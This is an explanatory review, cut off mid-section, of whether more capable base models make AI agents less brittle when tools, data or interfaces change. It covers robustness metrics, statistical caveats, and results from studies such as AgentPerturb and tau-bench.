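# Are stronger base models less brittle when an agent's environment changes?

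## What does it mean for an agent to be brittle, and how is brittleness measured?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It calls a tool or operates a screen, reads the result and picks its next action, until it finishes the task or gives up. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and fill in web forms, and usually choose between them by their scores in test environments where every page loads and every tool responds. An agent is *brittle* if a small change to its environment makes it fail a task it would otherwise complete, even though the task itself hasn't changed. Newer and larger language models score higher on the standard tests, but those scores don't show whether the models are also less brittle. If brittleness doesn't fade by itself as models improve, developers will have to work on it directly instead of waiting for the next model.

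*τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, has tasks such as moving a customer's flight to an earlier departure. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent can read or change the airline's database only through tools. When nothing goes wrong, the agent looks up the reservation, searches the day's flights, confirms the choice with the customer and calls the tool that changes the booking. After the conversation, the test compares the database with the state a correct agent would have left it in. The customer's instructions allow only one correct outcome.

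Conditions can get worse while the customer's request and the right answer stay the same. For example, the agent might work on the airline's website instead, where the button for changing a flight has moved from the top of the page into a menu. To find it, the agent needs what researchers call *grounding*, the skill of locating the place on a screen that an instruction refers to. The flight search could also time out. This is an *explicit fault* because the tool returns an error, and a sensible agent tries again. Or the search could return a garbled list that leaves out the earliest flight, with no sign that anything is missing. This is a *silent fault*, a result that looks plausible but is wrong. An agent that trusts it will book the wrong flight and report success.

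Changes like these are *environment perturbations*. They alter the environment's layout, its tools or the data those tools return, but the goal stays the same and the task can still be solved. Some are much milder. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rename a field from "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and write 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM, changes that would hardly slow down a human clerk. Rewording the customer's request is a different kind of test because it changes the instruction, not the environment.

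An agent consists of a *base model* and a *scaffold*. The base model here is the underlying language model, fine-tuned or not, though elsewhere the term often means a model before fine-tuning. The scaffold, which some papers call a harness, is the software that gives the model its tools, keeps its memory and runs the loop of action and observation. A good scaffold can compensate for a weak model, for instance by repeating a failed call before the model sees the error, so a comparison of models has to use the same scaffold for all of them. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) did this with fourteen models on 50 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% of the tasks and DeepSeek R1 completed 10%, though newer models have since replaced both. Because only the model varied, the 44-point difference comes from the model, at least under that scaffold. Another scaffold might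 have suited DeepSeek R1 better.

Researchers measure how much a perturbation hurts performance by running the same task with and without it and keeping everything else the same. The two runs form a *matched pair*. Over many pairs, the success rate without the change is the *clean score*, and the success rate with it is the *perturbed score*. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) accepts a pair only after a second language model has checked that just one thing changed, the goal is the same, some path still leads to success, and the task still runs.

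Solvability matters most for comparing models. If the altered website has no way to change a flight, every agent fails, and those failures provide no information about how brittle any of them is. They also bias the comparison, because a strong model that could change the flight on the original website loses more points than a weak model that already failed there, and so wrongly looks more brittle.

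Bad tasks are common enough to worry about. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, which left 26 sound tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% on the full set, or 27 tasks, so at least one of its successes must have come on a task with a known error. Still, a task that every agent fails in both its clean and perturbed versions does less harm than one that the perturbation makes impossible. It lowers both scores in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. This may be why Rabanser and colleagues saw accuracy jump on the sound tasks while robustness did not reliably change.

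### What "stronger" can mean

People call one model stronger than another for at least four reasons, and a result about one does not apply to the others.

Size is the oldest measure of a model's strength. Within a family of models from one developer, the larger member has more parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and often a similar training recipe. That makes the comparison fairly clean, but the effect of size can still differ between families. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the names and numbers in mathematics questions written in several languages and measured the share of accuracy that each model lost. In Google's Gemma-3 family, the loss grew as size increased from 4 billion to 12 billion to 27 billion parameters. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, the larger model lost less. These are written questions that involve no tools or screens, so the results are only weak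 evidence about agents.

A model can also be stronger because it reasons more. Some models learn in training to write out long reasoning before they answer. Many have a *thinking mode* that turns this reasoning on, or a *reasoning effort* setting that controls how much they do. Comparing the same model under two settings is the most controlled comparison available. More reasoning does not guarantee a better agent, even when nothing goes wrong. On the airline tasks of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4 scored 44% at both its ordinary setting and high effort, while o4-mini scored 22% at low effort and 18% at high, a difference of two tasks out of 50.

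"Stronger" can also mean newer. A newer model usually has different data, a different training method, more reasoning and more practice with tools, so a comparison across generations cannot separate the effects of these changes. It can still reveal a trend that a comparison by size misses. *None of the Others* (2025) altered multiple-choice questions to distinguish reasoning from memorized answers, and found that the drop in accuracy did not track model size well. Some of the largest models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had large drops, while a mid-sized model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, had the smallest average drop. Newer models tended to have smaller drops, with exceptions. Whether the study suggests that stronger models are less brittle therefore depends on whether "stronger" means larger or newer.

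Finally, a model may score higher on a composite capability index, a single number that pools results from many benchmarks. Xu and colleagues use the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Researchers can use an index to compare models even when companies do not publish the models' size or training. But a general average may poorly predict how a model performs on the particular task being tested, such as changing a flight.

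### Counting the loss

Write C for the clean score and P for the perturbed score. Three measures turn up again and again:

- absolute drop = C − P
- relative degradation = (C − P) / C
- capped ratio = min(P / C, 1)

The *absolute drop* is the number of percentage points by which a model's success rate falls. *Relative degradation* is the share of its original successes that the model loses. *Too Big to Fool* (2024), a study of deceptive prompts, prefers the relative figure because equal absolute drops can hide unequal damage. A fall from 80% to 75% is a loss of 6.25%, while a fall from 60% to 55% is a loss of 8.33%. Xu and colleagues also divide by the clean score, because a model that rarely succeeds has little to lose, and its small absolute drop could otherwise be mistaken for robustness. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) calls the same measure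 Robust Drop.

Rabanser and colleagues use the capped ratio. Below the cap, it gives the same information as relative degradation, since P / C is one minus the share lost. The cap matters only when a model does better under perturbation than without it. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents built on five models in a grid game, reports that added noise or disruption helped in some settings because it changed how the agent explored.

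Capping the ratio of perturbed to clean successes at 1 keeps a model from earning extra credit for luck, but it also biases the average downward. For example, a model that a perturbation does not affect might have 20 clean successes and, by chance, 18 successes on one perturbed run and 22 on another. The ratios are 0.9 and 1.1, which correctly average to 1. Capping the second ratio at 1 lowers the average to 0.95, so the model appears to have lost 5% of its performance. This bias is larger when there are fewer tasks.

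All three measures compare totals, so they can miss changes on individual tasks. If a perturbation makes a model fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, C and P are equal and all three measures show no loss. For code generation, *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* adds the fraction of pairs that changed in either direction. Agents often give different results on identical runs, so some pairs will differ even without a perturbation. Using this measure for agents therefore requires repeated clean runs to show how many pairs differ by chance.

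The choice of measure can change which model counts as more brittle. In an invented example, model A, the stronger one, falls from 80 to 64 successes in a hundred when the environment changes, and model B falls from 40 to 28. Model A is more brittle if we measure the absolute drop (16 points against 12), but less brittle if we measure the drop as a share of the original successes (20% against 30%).

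| | Model A | Model B | Which looks less brittle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 80 | 40 | |
| Perturbed score | 64 | 28 | |
| Absolute drop | 16 points | 12 points | B |
| Relative degradation | 20% | 30% | A |
| Capped ratio | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| Growth in failures | 1.8-fold (20 to 36) | 1.2-fold (60 to 72) | B |

All of these figures are correct. A lost more points than B but a smaller share of its successes, and A's failures nearly doubled while B's grew by a fifth. Which figure matters depends on what the reader needs to know. A manager who staffed a help desk to handle 20 failed bookings in a hundred, and now faces 36, will care about the growth in failures. A researcher who wants to know whether A has some protection that B lacks has reason to look at the share of successes lost. A buyer who only wants bookings changed will look at the perturbed scores, where A leads by 36 points.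 A stronger model can therefore be the better choice in a messy environment even if it is no less brittle.

### What equal brittleness would look like

It helps to know what the numbers would be if capability gave no protection whatever. Suppose a perturbation breaks each step of a run with probability q, the same for every model, and that one broken step ruins the run. A single step survives with probability 1 − q. If the breaks are independent, all n steps survive with probability (1 − q)^n, and so

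P = C × (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.02 and n = 10, every model keeps (0.98)^10, or about 82%, of its successes, whether its clean score is 90 or 9. This is a null hypothesis, the pattern to expect if stronger models are no less brittle. A stronger model counts as less brittle only if it keeps a larger share of its successes than a weaker model does.

Under this hypothesis, a model with a clean score of 80 falls to about 65, and a model with a clean score of 40 falls to about 33. The stronger model loses about twice as many points, although the perturbation affects both models in the same way. Any study that plots absolute drops against capability should therefore find that stronger models lose more points, even if all the models are equally robust.

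*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reworded benchmark questions without changing their meaning and tested 23 language models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it found a strong correlation (r = 0.84) between a model's size and its drop in accuracy, which it takes as a sign that larger models are less robust on the test. But larger models usually start from higher scores, so they would lose more points even if every model lost the same share of its score. Guessing adds to the effect, because a model that picks at random among four options gets a quarter of the answers right however the questions are worded, which leaves low-scoring models fewer points to lose. The correlation therefore does not establish that larger models are more brittle, but it does not suggest that they are less brittle either. The Gemma-3 result in *MGSM-Pro* is harder to discount because it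 already uses the relative drop.

The constant-share hypothesis is crude. Real agents depart from it in various ways, several of which have nothing to do with robustness.

Models take different numbers of steps. A model that changes the booking in six steps keeps (0.98)^6, or 89%, of its successes. One that takes twenty, perhaps because it double-checks everything, keeps 67%. The careful model then looks more brittle simply because it gives the environment more chances to go wrong. (If the double-checking also catches errors, the two effects pull against each other, and only an experiment can say which one wins.)

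Strong and weak models also solve different tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a test take five steps and half take twenty. A weak model solves only the short ones, and under the same 2% risk of failure per step it keeps 90% of its successes. A strong model solves them all and keeps 90% of the short ones but only 67% of the long ones, or 79% overall. The strong model's relative degradation is about twice as large, even though both models are equally brittle per step, because its successes include the long tasks. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that both models can solve on a clean run.

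Selecting tasks because the agent solved them in a single clean run can create a drop in measured performance by itself. If an agent solves a task half the time, and a researcher selects the task because one clean run succeeded, the agent will fail the next run half the time even with no perturbation. Several clean runs of each task guard against this, but many studies lack the resources for them.

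The remaining part, and the one that should be called robustness, is the ability to recover from broken steps. If a model notices half of the broken steps and repairs them, by retrying the search or asking for the flight list again, its effective risk per step falls from 2% to 1%, and over ten steps it keeps 90% of its successes instead of 82%. A stronger base model might recover more often, since noticing that a result makes no sense takes the same sort of judgment as solving the task. But it might do no better if training rewarded only the standard sequence of steps and never required the model to check a result.

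### Effective robustness, an idea from image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that assign labels to photographs, ran into the same difficulty before language-model agents existed. They had many methods meant to make classifiers robust, and they usually supported a method by showing that it raised accuracy on a harder, "shifted" set of images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that a classifier might score higher on the shifted images merely because it was a better classifier. In the paper's example, one model drops from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points while the first loses five.

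"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models in 213 conditions. One of the shifted tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had gathered by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet, the field's standard collection. People label both sets about equally well, so a robust classifier should do as well on the new set as on the original. This is the image-classification counterpart of requiring that an agent's task stay solvable when its environment changes. All 78 models with ordinary training did worse on ImageNetV2. When their ImageNetV2 accuracy is plotted against their ImageNet accuracy, they lie almost exactly on a straight line below the diagonal where the two would be equal, so one can predict a model's ImageNetV2 accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy.

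The line gave them a baseline. Write β(x) for the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with clean accuracy x. The *effective robustness* of a model f is then

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(clean accuracy of f)

A model on the line has ρ = 0, however accurate it is. A model above the line does better under the shift than its accuracy on the original test predicts. By this standard, most of the special methods achieved little on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped, but only a little. The best such model on ImageNetV2, trained on 300 million images, cut the accuracy drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model trained on the same images ended slightly below the line, at ρ = −0.23.

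A positive ρ also doesn't prove that a model is better. Some classifiers trained on images altered to fool them scored an average of 6.7 points above the trend on video frames. Yet versions of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the ordinary version. Their clean accuracy had fallen so much that the trend predicted an even lower score. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces. Despite its name, it is unrelated to relative degradation. A method can similarly make an agent look less brittle by making it worse at the clean task.

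In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to test how generally the straight-line relationship between clean and shifted scores holds. The line fit many pairs of clean and shifted tests very closely; for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the clean score accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the shifted score. Changing the size of the models, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but did not move the line itself. If agents behaved this way, a stronger base model would reliably score higher in a perturbed environment, but its extra capability would add no robustness beyond what the clean score already predicts.

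The pattern has exceptions. Classifiers with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Some artificial noise also broke the trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy training data, combined with input features irrelevant to the task, can reverse the relation, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse after the shift. Improving a model on the clean test could therefore make it more brittle, and the classifier results don't rule this out for agents.

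The difficulty in applying effective robustness to agents is choosing the shape of the baseline, which the image researchers could settle with data. The constant-share hypothesis gives one possible baseline, a straight line through the origin with slope (1 − q)^n. But Taori et al. and Miller et al. both stretched their axes near 0 and 100%, because a score confined to that range cannot follow a straight line forever, and this improved their fits. One way to stretch an axis is to plot the odds, successes divided by failures, on a logarithmic scale.

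Which of the two constructed models looks more brittle depends on the scale used to compare them. A kept 80% of its successes. If every model kept that share, B would have fallen from 40% to 32%, so its actual score of 28% is four points below expectation. In terms of odds, A went from 4 to 1.78 and kept 44%. If every model kept 44% of its odds, B would have fallen to 23%, so 28% is five points above expectation. Taori and colleagues had 78 ordinary classifiers, enough to see which curve the models followed. Xu and colleagues have ten models and Rabanser and colleagues fifteen, and so few points scattered around a trend often fit more than one curve.

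Effective robustness also compares a model with its contemporaries. If every model released in a year withstood broken tools better than its predecessors, a line fitted to that year's models would sit higher, and each model would have a ρ near zero. Measuring progress between generations requires comparing new models against the old line. The classifiers shared a known training set, which gave "shifted" an exact meaning, but the training data of most commercial language models is not public, so the "clean" website in an agent test may be no closer to what the model saw in training than the altered one.

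In the same study, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial damage, such as blur and added noise, only weakly predicted robustness to the natural differences between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 (the correlation was 0.24). Most perturbations in agent tests are artificial too, since researchers inject the timeouts and move the buttons themselves. A model that copes well with these injected faults might still fail to cope with real ones, such as those in an airline's systems.

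### Ceilings and floors

A test can also fail to separate models because their scores cluster near one end of the scale. Clustering near the top is called a *ceiling effect*, and it occurs when a perturbation is so mild that nearly every model handles it. Rabanser and colleagues report this effect for both tool faults and environment changes. Their fault test was milder than its stated rate of one faulty call in five suggests. According to the published pseudocode, automatic retries clear most of the faults, and multiplying out the probabilities leaves only about 2% of calls with a lasting one. Models that all keep nearly all of their successes under such conditions may differ a great deal under harsher ones.

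At the bottom of the score range, a *floor effect* hides differences because the models have few successes to lose. DeepSeek R1's 10% on the airline tasks is five successes out of 50, so losing one is a relative degradation of 20% and losing two is 40%, with no possible value in between. The sampling error on a score of 10% from 50 tasks is about four points, while a 30% relative loss would be only three. Dividing by a small clean score magnifies the noise in it, so relative degradation is least trustworthy for the weakest models, which make up one end of any comparison by capability.

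Small changes in score have a large effect on relative degradation when scores are low, and on the growth in failures when scores are high. A fall from 98 to 96 is a relative degradation of 2%, but it doubles the number of failures. A fall from 4 to 2 is a relative degradation of 50%, but failures grow by only 2%. Comparisons are safest between models with mid-range clean scores, which is a problem when comparing the strongest models with the weakest, because their scores may be near the extremes.

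The way researchers choose test items can create a floor effect, where weaker models all score close to chance. To build ImageNet-A, researchers collected many photographs and kept only those that ResNet-50 misclassified. When Taori and colleagues plotted their models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on the standard test, the line was bent instead of straight. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Above that point, each extra percentage point on the standard test came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Much of this steep rise reflects how the images were selected rather than a sudden gain in robustness, because they were hard for ResNet-50 in particular and later models did not make all the same mistakes.

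The same can happen with agents. If a researcher tries many altered web pages on last year's model and keeps only the ones it fails on, that model will score near zero by construction, and this year's model will look much less brittle by comparison. It is safer to choose the perturbations before running any model, or at least to choose them using a model that isn't being compared.

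## Do more capable models lose less under the same perturbations?

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu and colleagues gave ten recent models from seven developers the same tasks with the same disturbances. On average, models with higher general scores kept a larger share of their successes, but the trend was weak, and ten models are too few to tell it apart from chance.

Xu and colleagues took 25 tasks from each of two existing benchmarks and made twelve altered copies of every task. For the first benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote assignments from their own work, such as finding a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a valuation model and a set of accounts. The second, Toolathlon (*The Tool Decathlon*, 2025), has long tasks spread over 32 applications.

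Each of the twelve copies damages one of four targets in one of three ways. The targets are the user's request, the written procedures for the job, the record of earlier conversation, and the descriptions of the tools. For each target, one copy lacks something the agent needs, one adds irrelevant material, and one contains an error. For example, in a coding task, the procedure "test before merge" might become "merge before test", or a tool's description might omit a required argument. If the missing information can't be found elsewhere, the agent can still succeed by asking a simulated user for it. Each model ran 25 clean and 300 perturbed episodes per benchmark, always with OpenAI's Codex CLI as the scaffold.

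Only some of these copies change the agent's environment. Three of the twelve alter the user's request. The procedures and earlier conversation also reach the agent as text attached to the request. Of the targets, only the tool descriptions clearly belong to the environment. The study is therefore better evidence about faulty information than about broken websites or failing tools.

### A weak trend among ten models

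Every model performed worse on both benchmarks under the perturbations. The table orders the models by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. "Loss" means relative degradation.

| Model | Index | APEX-Agents, clean to perturbed | Loss | Toolathlon, clean to perturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 to 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 to 28.3 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 to 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 to 29.7 | 12.6% |
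| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 to 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 to 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 to 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 to 7.1 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 to 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 to 24.1 | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 to 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 to 7.1 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 to 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 to 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 to 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 to 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 to 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 to 8.3 | 48.1% |
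| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 to 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 to 18.7 | 22.1% |

The average score fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents, from 70.3 to 55.0, and by 26.4% on Toolathlon, from 25.0 to 18.4. These percentages give more weight to models with high scores. Averaging each model's percentage loss instead raises the Toolathlon figure to 29.9%, because several of the lowest-scoring models lost the largest shares of their scores.

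To test for a trend, Xu and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by the share of their score that they kept, then measured how closely the two rankings agree. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. The researchers then randomly reassigned the capability scores 100,000 times to see how often chance alone produces a correlation that strong. With ten models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and both correlations are well below that.

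Xu and colleagues also point out that the three most capable models lost less than half as much on average as the other seven (8.0% against 27.4% on APEX-Agents, and 17.4% against 35.2% on Toolathlon). But this result depends on the cutoff between the groups. The fourth most capable model, Qwen3.8-Max, is only two index points below the third, and moving it into the top group raises that group's average loss to about two thirds of the others' on both benchmarks.

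### Models that break the pattern

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one index point apart, and Flash scores slightly higher on the clean APEX-Agents tasks, at 88 against 84. Under perturbation, Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6%, so choosing by clean score would have favored the model that ended 33 points lower. On Toolathlon, however, the two models lost almost equal shares of their scores.

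Across all ten models, robustness on APEX-Agents is almost uncorrelated with robustness on Toolathlon, with a rank correlation of about 0.05. GLM-5.2, for example, has an index score 12 points higher than its predecessor, GLM-5.1. It lost less than GLM-5.1 on APEX-Agents but two and a half times as much on Toolathlon, where it also did worse on the clean tasks. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss on APEX-Agents but ranked in the middle on Toolathlon. If general capability made models more robust to perturbations in general, the two rankings ought to be more similar.

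One reason may be that the most harmful disturbances differed between the two benchmarks. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request did by far the most harm, and recovering from it can require the agent to ask a question. On APEX-Agents, the harm was spread more evenly, with faulty procedures and irrelevant material near the top. A model that tends to ask questions could therefore keep its score on Toolathlon but benefit little on APEX-Agents. Xu and colleagues base this breakdown on averages over only five of the models, so it can't show which models ask questions.

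The index may also be the wrong measure of capability here, since it poorly predicts even the clean scores on APEX-Agents (a rank correlation of about 0.27). The alternative is to use each model's clean score on the same benchmark. On Toolathlon, models with higher clean scores kept a clearly larger share of their score under perturbation (a correlation of about 0.77), but on APEX-Agents there was essentially no relationship (about −0.12). The Toolathlon result is striking because errors in the clean scores tend to lower the correlation, as a lucky clean run raises both a model's clean score and its apparent loss. Still, it is one strong correlation out of several that could be calculated from the same ten models, and it needs to be repeated on new tasks.

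### How much the numbers can bear

The clean score is the weak point in this comparison because it comes from a single run of each of 25 tasks, while a model's perturbed score averages 300 episodes. Qwen3.8-Max solved three of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks, or 12%, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Its loss was 41%, but it would have been 11% if the model had solved two clean tasks and 56% if it had solved four.

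Agents do vary that much between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models under two scaffolds ten times each on 500 software tasks. With nothing changed, the gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was often around 1.5 points. On a test with a twentieth as many tasks, the same randomness would produce a standard deviation of nearly 7 points, which is almost two tasks out of 25. (This assumes a similar mix of stable and unstable tasks.)

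Other tests show that such swings come from variation between repeated runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a coding benchmark, includes five identical runs of GLM-5.1, one of the ten models in *AgentPerturb*. The model passed 15 of the 32 test points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at a task and 0.10 on another. For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues ran every task eight times, and GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once on 40.0% of the tasks but all eight times on only 11.0%.

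This uncertainty could explain some of the exceptions, but not all of them. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash to have lost only 4.4% on APEX-Agents, as V4-Pro did, its true clean score would have to be 49 instead of 88, a difference far larger than chance could produce. The reversal between the GLM models is less certain. If GLM-5.2 had solved one fewer clean Toolathlon task and GLM-5.1 one more, the gap between their losses would have shrunk from 33 points to about eight. Kimi-K3's 2.5% loss on APEX-Agents is a single point, or a quarter of one task, and one more clean success would have raised it to 11%.

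The choice of tasks is also a concern. Xu and colleagues count 79 tasks in Toolathlon but report results for only the 25 on which the clean run and all twelve perturbed runs finished within their computing budget. That rule probably removes long tasks, and it may remove tasks on which a perturbation sent agents into loops that used up the budget. A model's ability to recover would matter most on those tasks. Xu and colleagues also say they used all 25 tasks in APEX-Agents, but Vidgen and colleagues published 480, so it is unclear how the 25 were chosen.

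The clean APEX-Agents scores are also hard to reconcile with published ones. Claude Opus 5 scores 81.0 in *AgentPerturb*, but it leads the benchmark's own leaderboard with 43.5%, according to *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* by Mercor, the company that built the benchmark. Partial credit explains some of the difference, since *AgentPerturb* gives it on this benchmark and the leaderboard doesn't. But partial credit should have raised Kimi-K3's score too, and its clean score of 40.0 is slightly below the 41.0 that its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists for APEX-Agents. The scaffold or the 30-minute limit on each episode may have lowered Kimi-K3's score. If so, its small loss under perturbation reflects only the tasks it could complete in those conditions, which may have been the easy ones.

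Some models may have run in a weaker setting than their capability scores imply. The scores are the highest published for each model family, usually at maximum reasoning effort, but the test records omit the effort level for some models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also chose which part of each task to disturb and was one of the ten models tested. It is unclear whether this helped it.

Even with perfect measurements, a comparison of ten models would have an 80% chance of detecting a relationship only if the true correlation were around 0.8, by the standard formulas. Detecting a true correlation of 0.35 reliably would take about 60 models. The correlations that Xu and colleagues observed are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so they don't show whether capability helps a little, a lot or not at all. However, models with nearly equal index scores had very different results,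 which is evidence against the idea that capability alone determines how much a model loses.

### What the failed runs looked like

To see how perturbations cause failures, Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after solving the clean version. In 27 runs, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the last, it stated the problem plainly, concluded that it couldn't finish, and stopped without asking the user or checking the source again. The agent never voiced a suspicion that the instructions, the conversation or a tool's output had changed. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer.

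In one APEX-Agents task that the researchers traced, the agent failed after a single number was removed from its notes. The agent had to work out how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its earnings, the buyer was paying 4.5 times earnings for the target, and the target earned $466 million, so the right answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The perturbation deleted the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, although the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings and reported 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million, which is the purchase price of the target.

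The audit covers only failures, so it can't show how often V4-Flash notices a fault. A run in which the agent spotted the missing number and looked it up would have succeeded and been left out of the sample. It also can't show whether stronger models notice faults more often. The natural comparison would be an audit of V4-Pro, which kept nearly all of its score on the same APEX-Agents tasks.

The counts also don't match the scores on APEX-Agents. The 30 runs are supposed to be all the cases of their kind, 20 from Toolathlon and 10 from APEX-Agents. The Toolathlon count fits, since a fall from 28.0 to 21.4 over 300 episodes is about 20 successes. But the fall from 88 to 47 on APEX-Agents is equivalent to about 123 full successes, which ten outright failures cannot explain. Partial credit could account for the difference if most of the perturbed work got worse without failing outright. However,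 eight of the ten clean scores on this benchmark are exact multiples of four, the pattern that all-or-nothing scoring of 25 tasks would produce. Until this mismatch is explained, V4-Flash's 46.6% loss is less reliable than its size suggests. Excluding the model barely changes the overall trend, moving the correlation on APEX-Agents only from 0.30 to 0.26.

Success rates also don't measure how many more tokens (the chunks of text developers count to meter a model's use) an agent needs to recover. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average under perturbation than without it, and the model completed 44% fewer tasks per million tokens. The median successful run used about as many tokens as before, so a few runs that used far more account for the increase. In one episode that Xu and colleagues traced, misleading notes about the tools led an agent to guess at argument formats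 until a call worked at the sixth step, whereas the agent made the same call at the second step in the clean run. Two models with equal losses in success rate could therefore differ a lot in how many tokens their successful runs use. The researchers measured this increase only for Hunyuan-3-High, so it remains unknown whether more capable models need fewer extra tokens to recover.

### Rankings in a grid game

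A second comparison uses a much simpler world, a game on a square grid. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka had five models play it. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 25 cells around it and may misread up to a fifth of them. Some moves fail at random, hazards spread, and every 50 steps the game moves the agent somewhere else. The models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes.

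| Model | Games won, 6×6 | Games won, 8×8 | Games won, 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka stress that the rankings are unstable and that a weaker model can beat a stronger one. Most of that instability could be chance. With 50 games each, two models that win about 40% of the time will often differ by ten points by luck. Gemini 3 Flash's 14-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro on the middle grid could also be luck, and over all 150 games Flash won 41% and Pro 39%. Only Qwen3 differs clearly from the rest. It used much of its energy early by interacting with whatever was next to it, and rarely used any to look around first.

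It is also debatable which of the Gemini models is weaker. Vidgen and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash completed 24.0% of the original, unperturbed APEX-Agents tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro completed 18.4%. Flash's good results in the grid are therefore surprising only if we rank the models by their place in the product line.

The table can't show whether models rank similarly with and without disturbances, because every game in it had them switched on. Further tests started from an undisturbed game and added one disturbance at a time. Some models appeared to improve. For example, GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the game moved it every ten steps. But each score in those tests averages only five games, so a single win or loss shifts it by 20 points. GPT-5 mini finished its successful games in the fewest steps on all three grids after scanning its surroundings early on, so strategy may matter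 as well as general ability. However, those step counts leave out the games each model lost. Replaying the same 150 games with every disturbance off would supply the missing undisturbed scores.

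## Has robustness improved from one model generation to the next?

Xu and colleagues compared ten models, all recent, so their results can't show whether today's models are less brittle than those of two years ago. That requires testing old and new models on the same tasks with the same disturbances. Rabanser and colleagues did this with fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). They report that accuracy rose steadily over that period while reliability improved only a little.

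The data don't show that new models are about as brittle as old ones. Most of the reliability score is unrelated to changes in the environment, and the changes in the study were so mild that performance barely dropped for most models, old and new.

The study used the 26 sound airline tasks from *τ-bench* and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Each GAIA question has one short correct answer, but finding it can require browsing the web, reading files and running code. Each model attempted every task five times with nothing changed, and then again under three kinds of disturbance. In the fault test, one in five tool calls had a simulated failure. In the environment test, the tools used different field names and date formats. In the paraphrase test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. After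 each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

### What the reliability score measures

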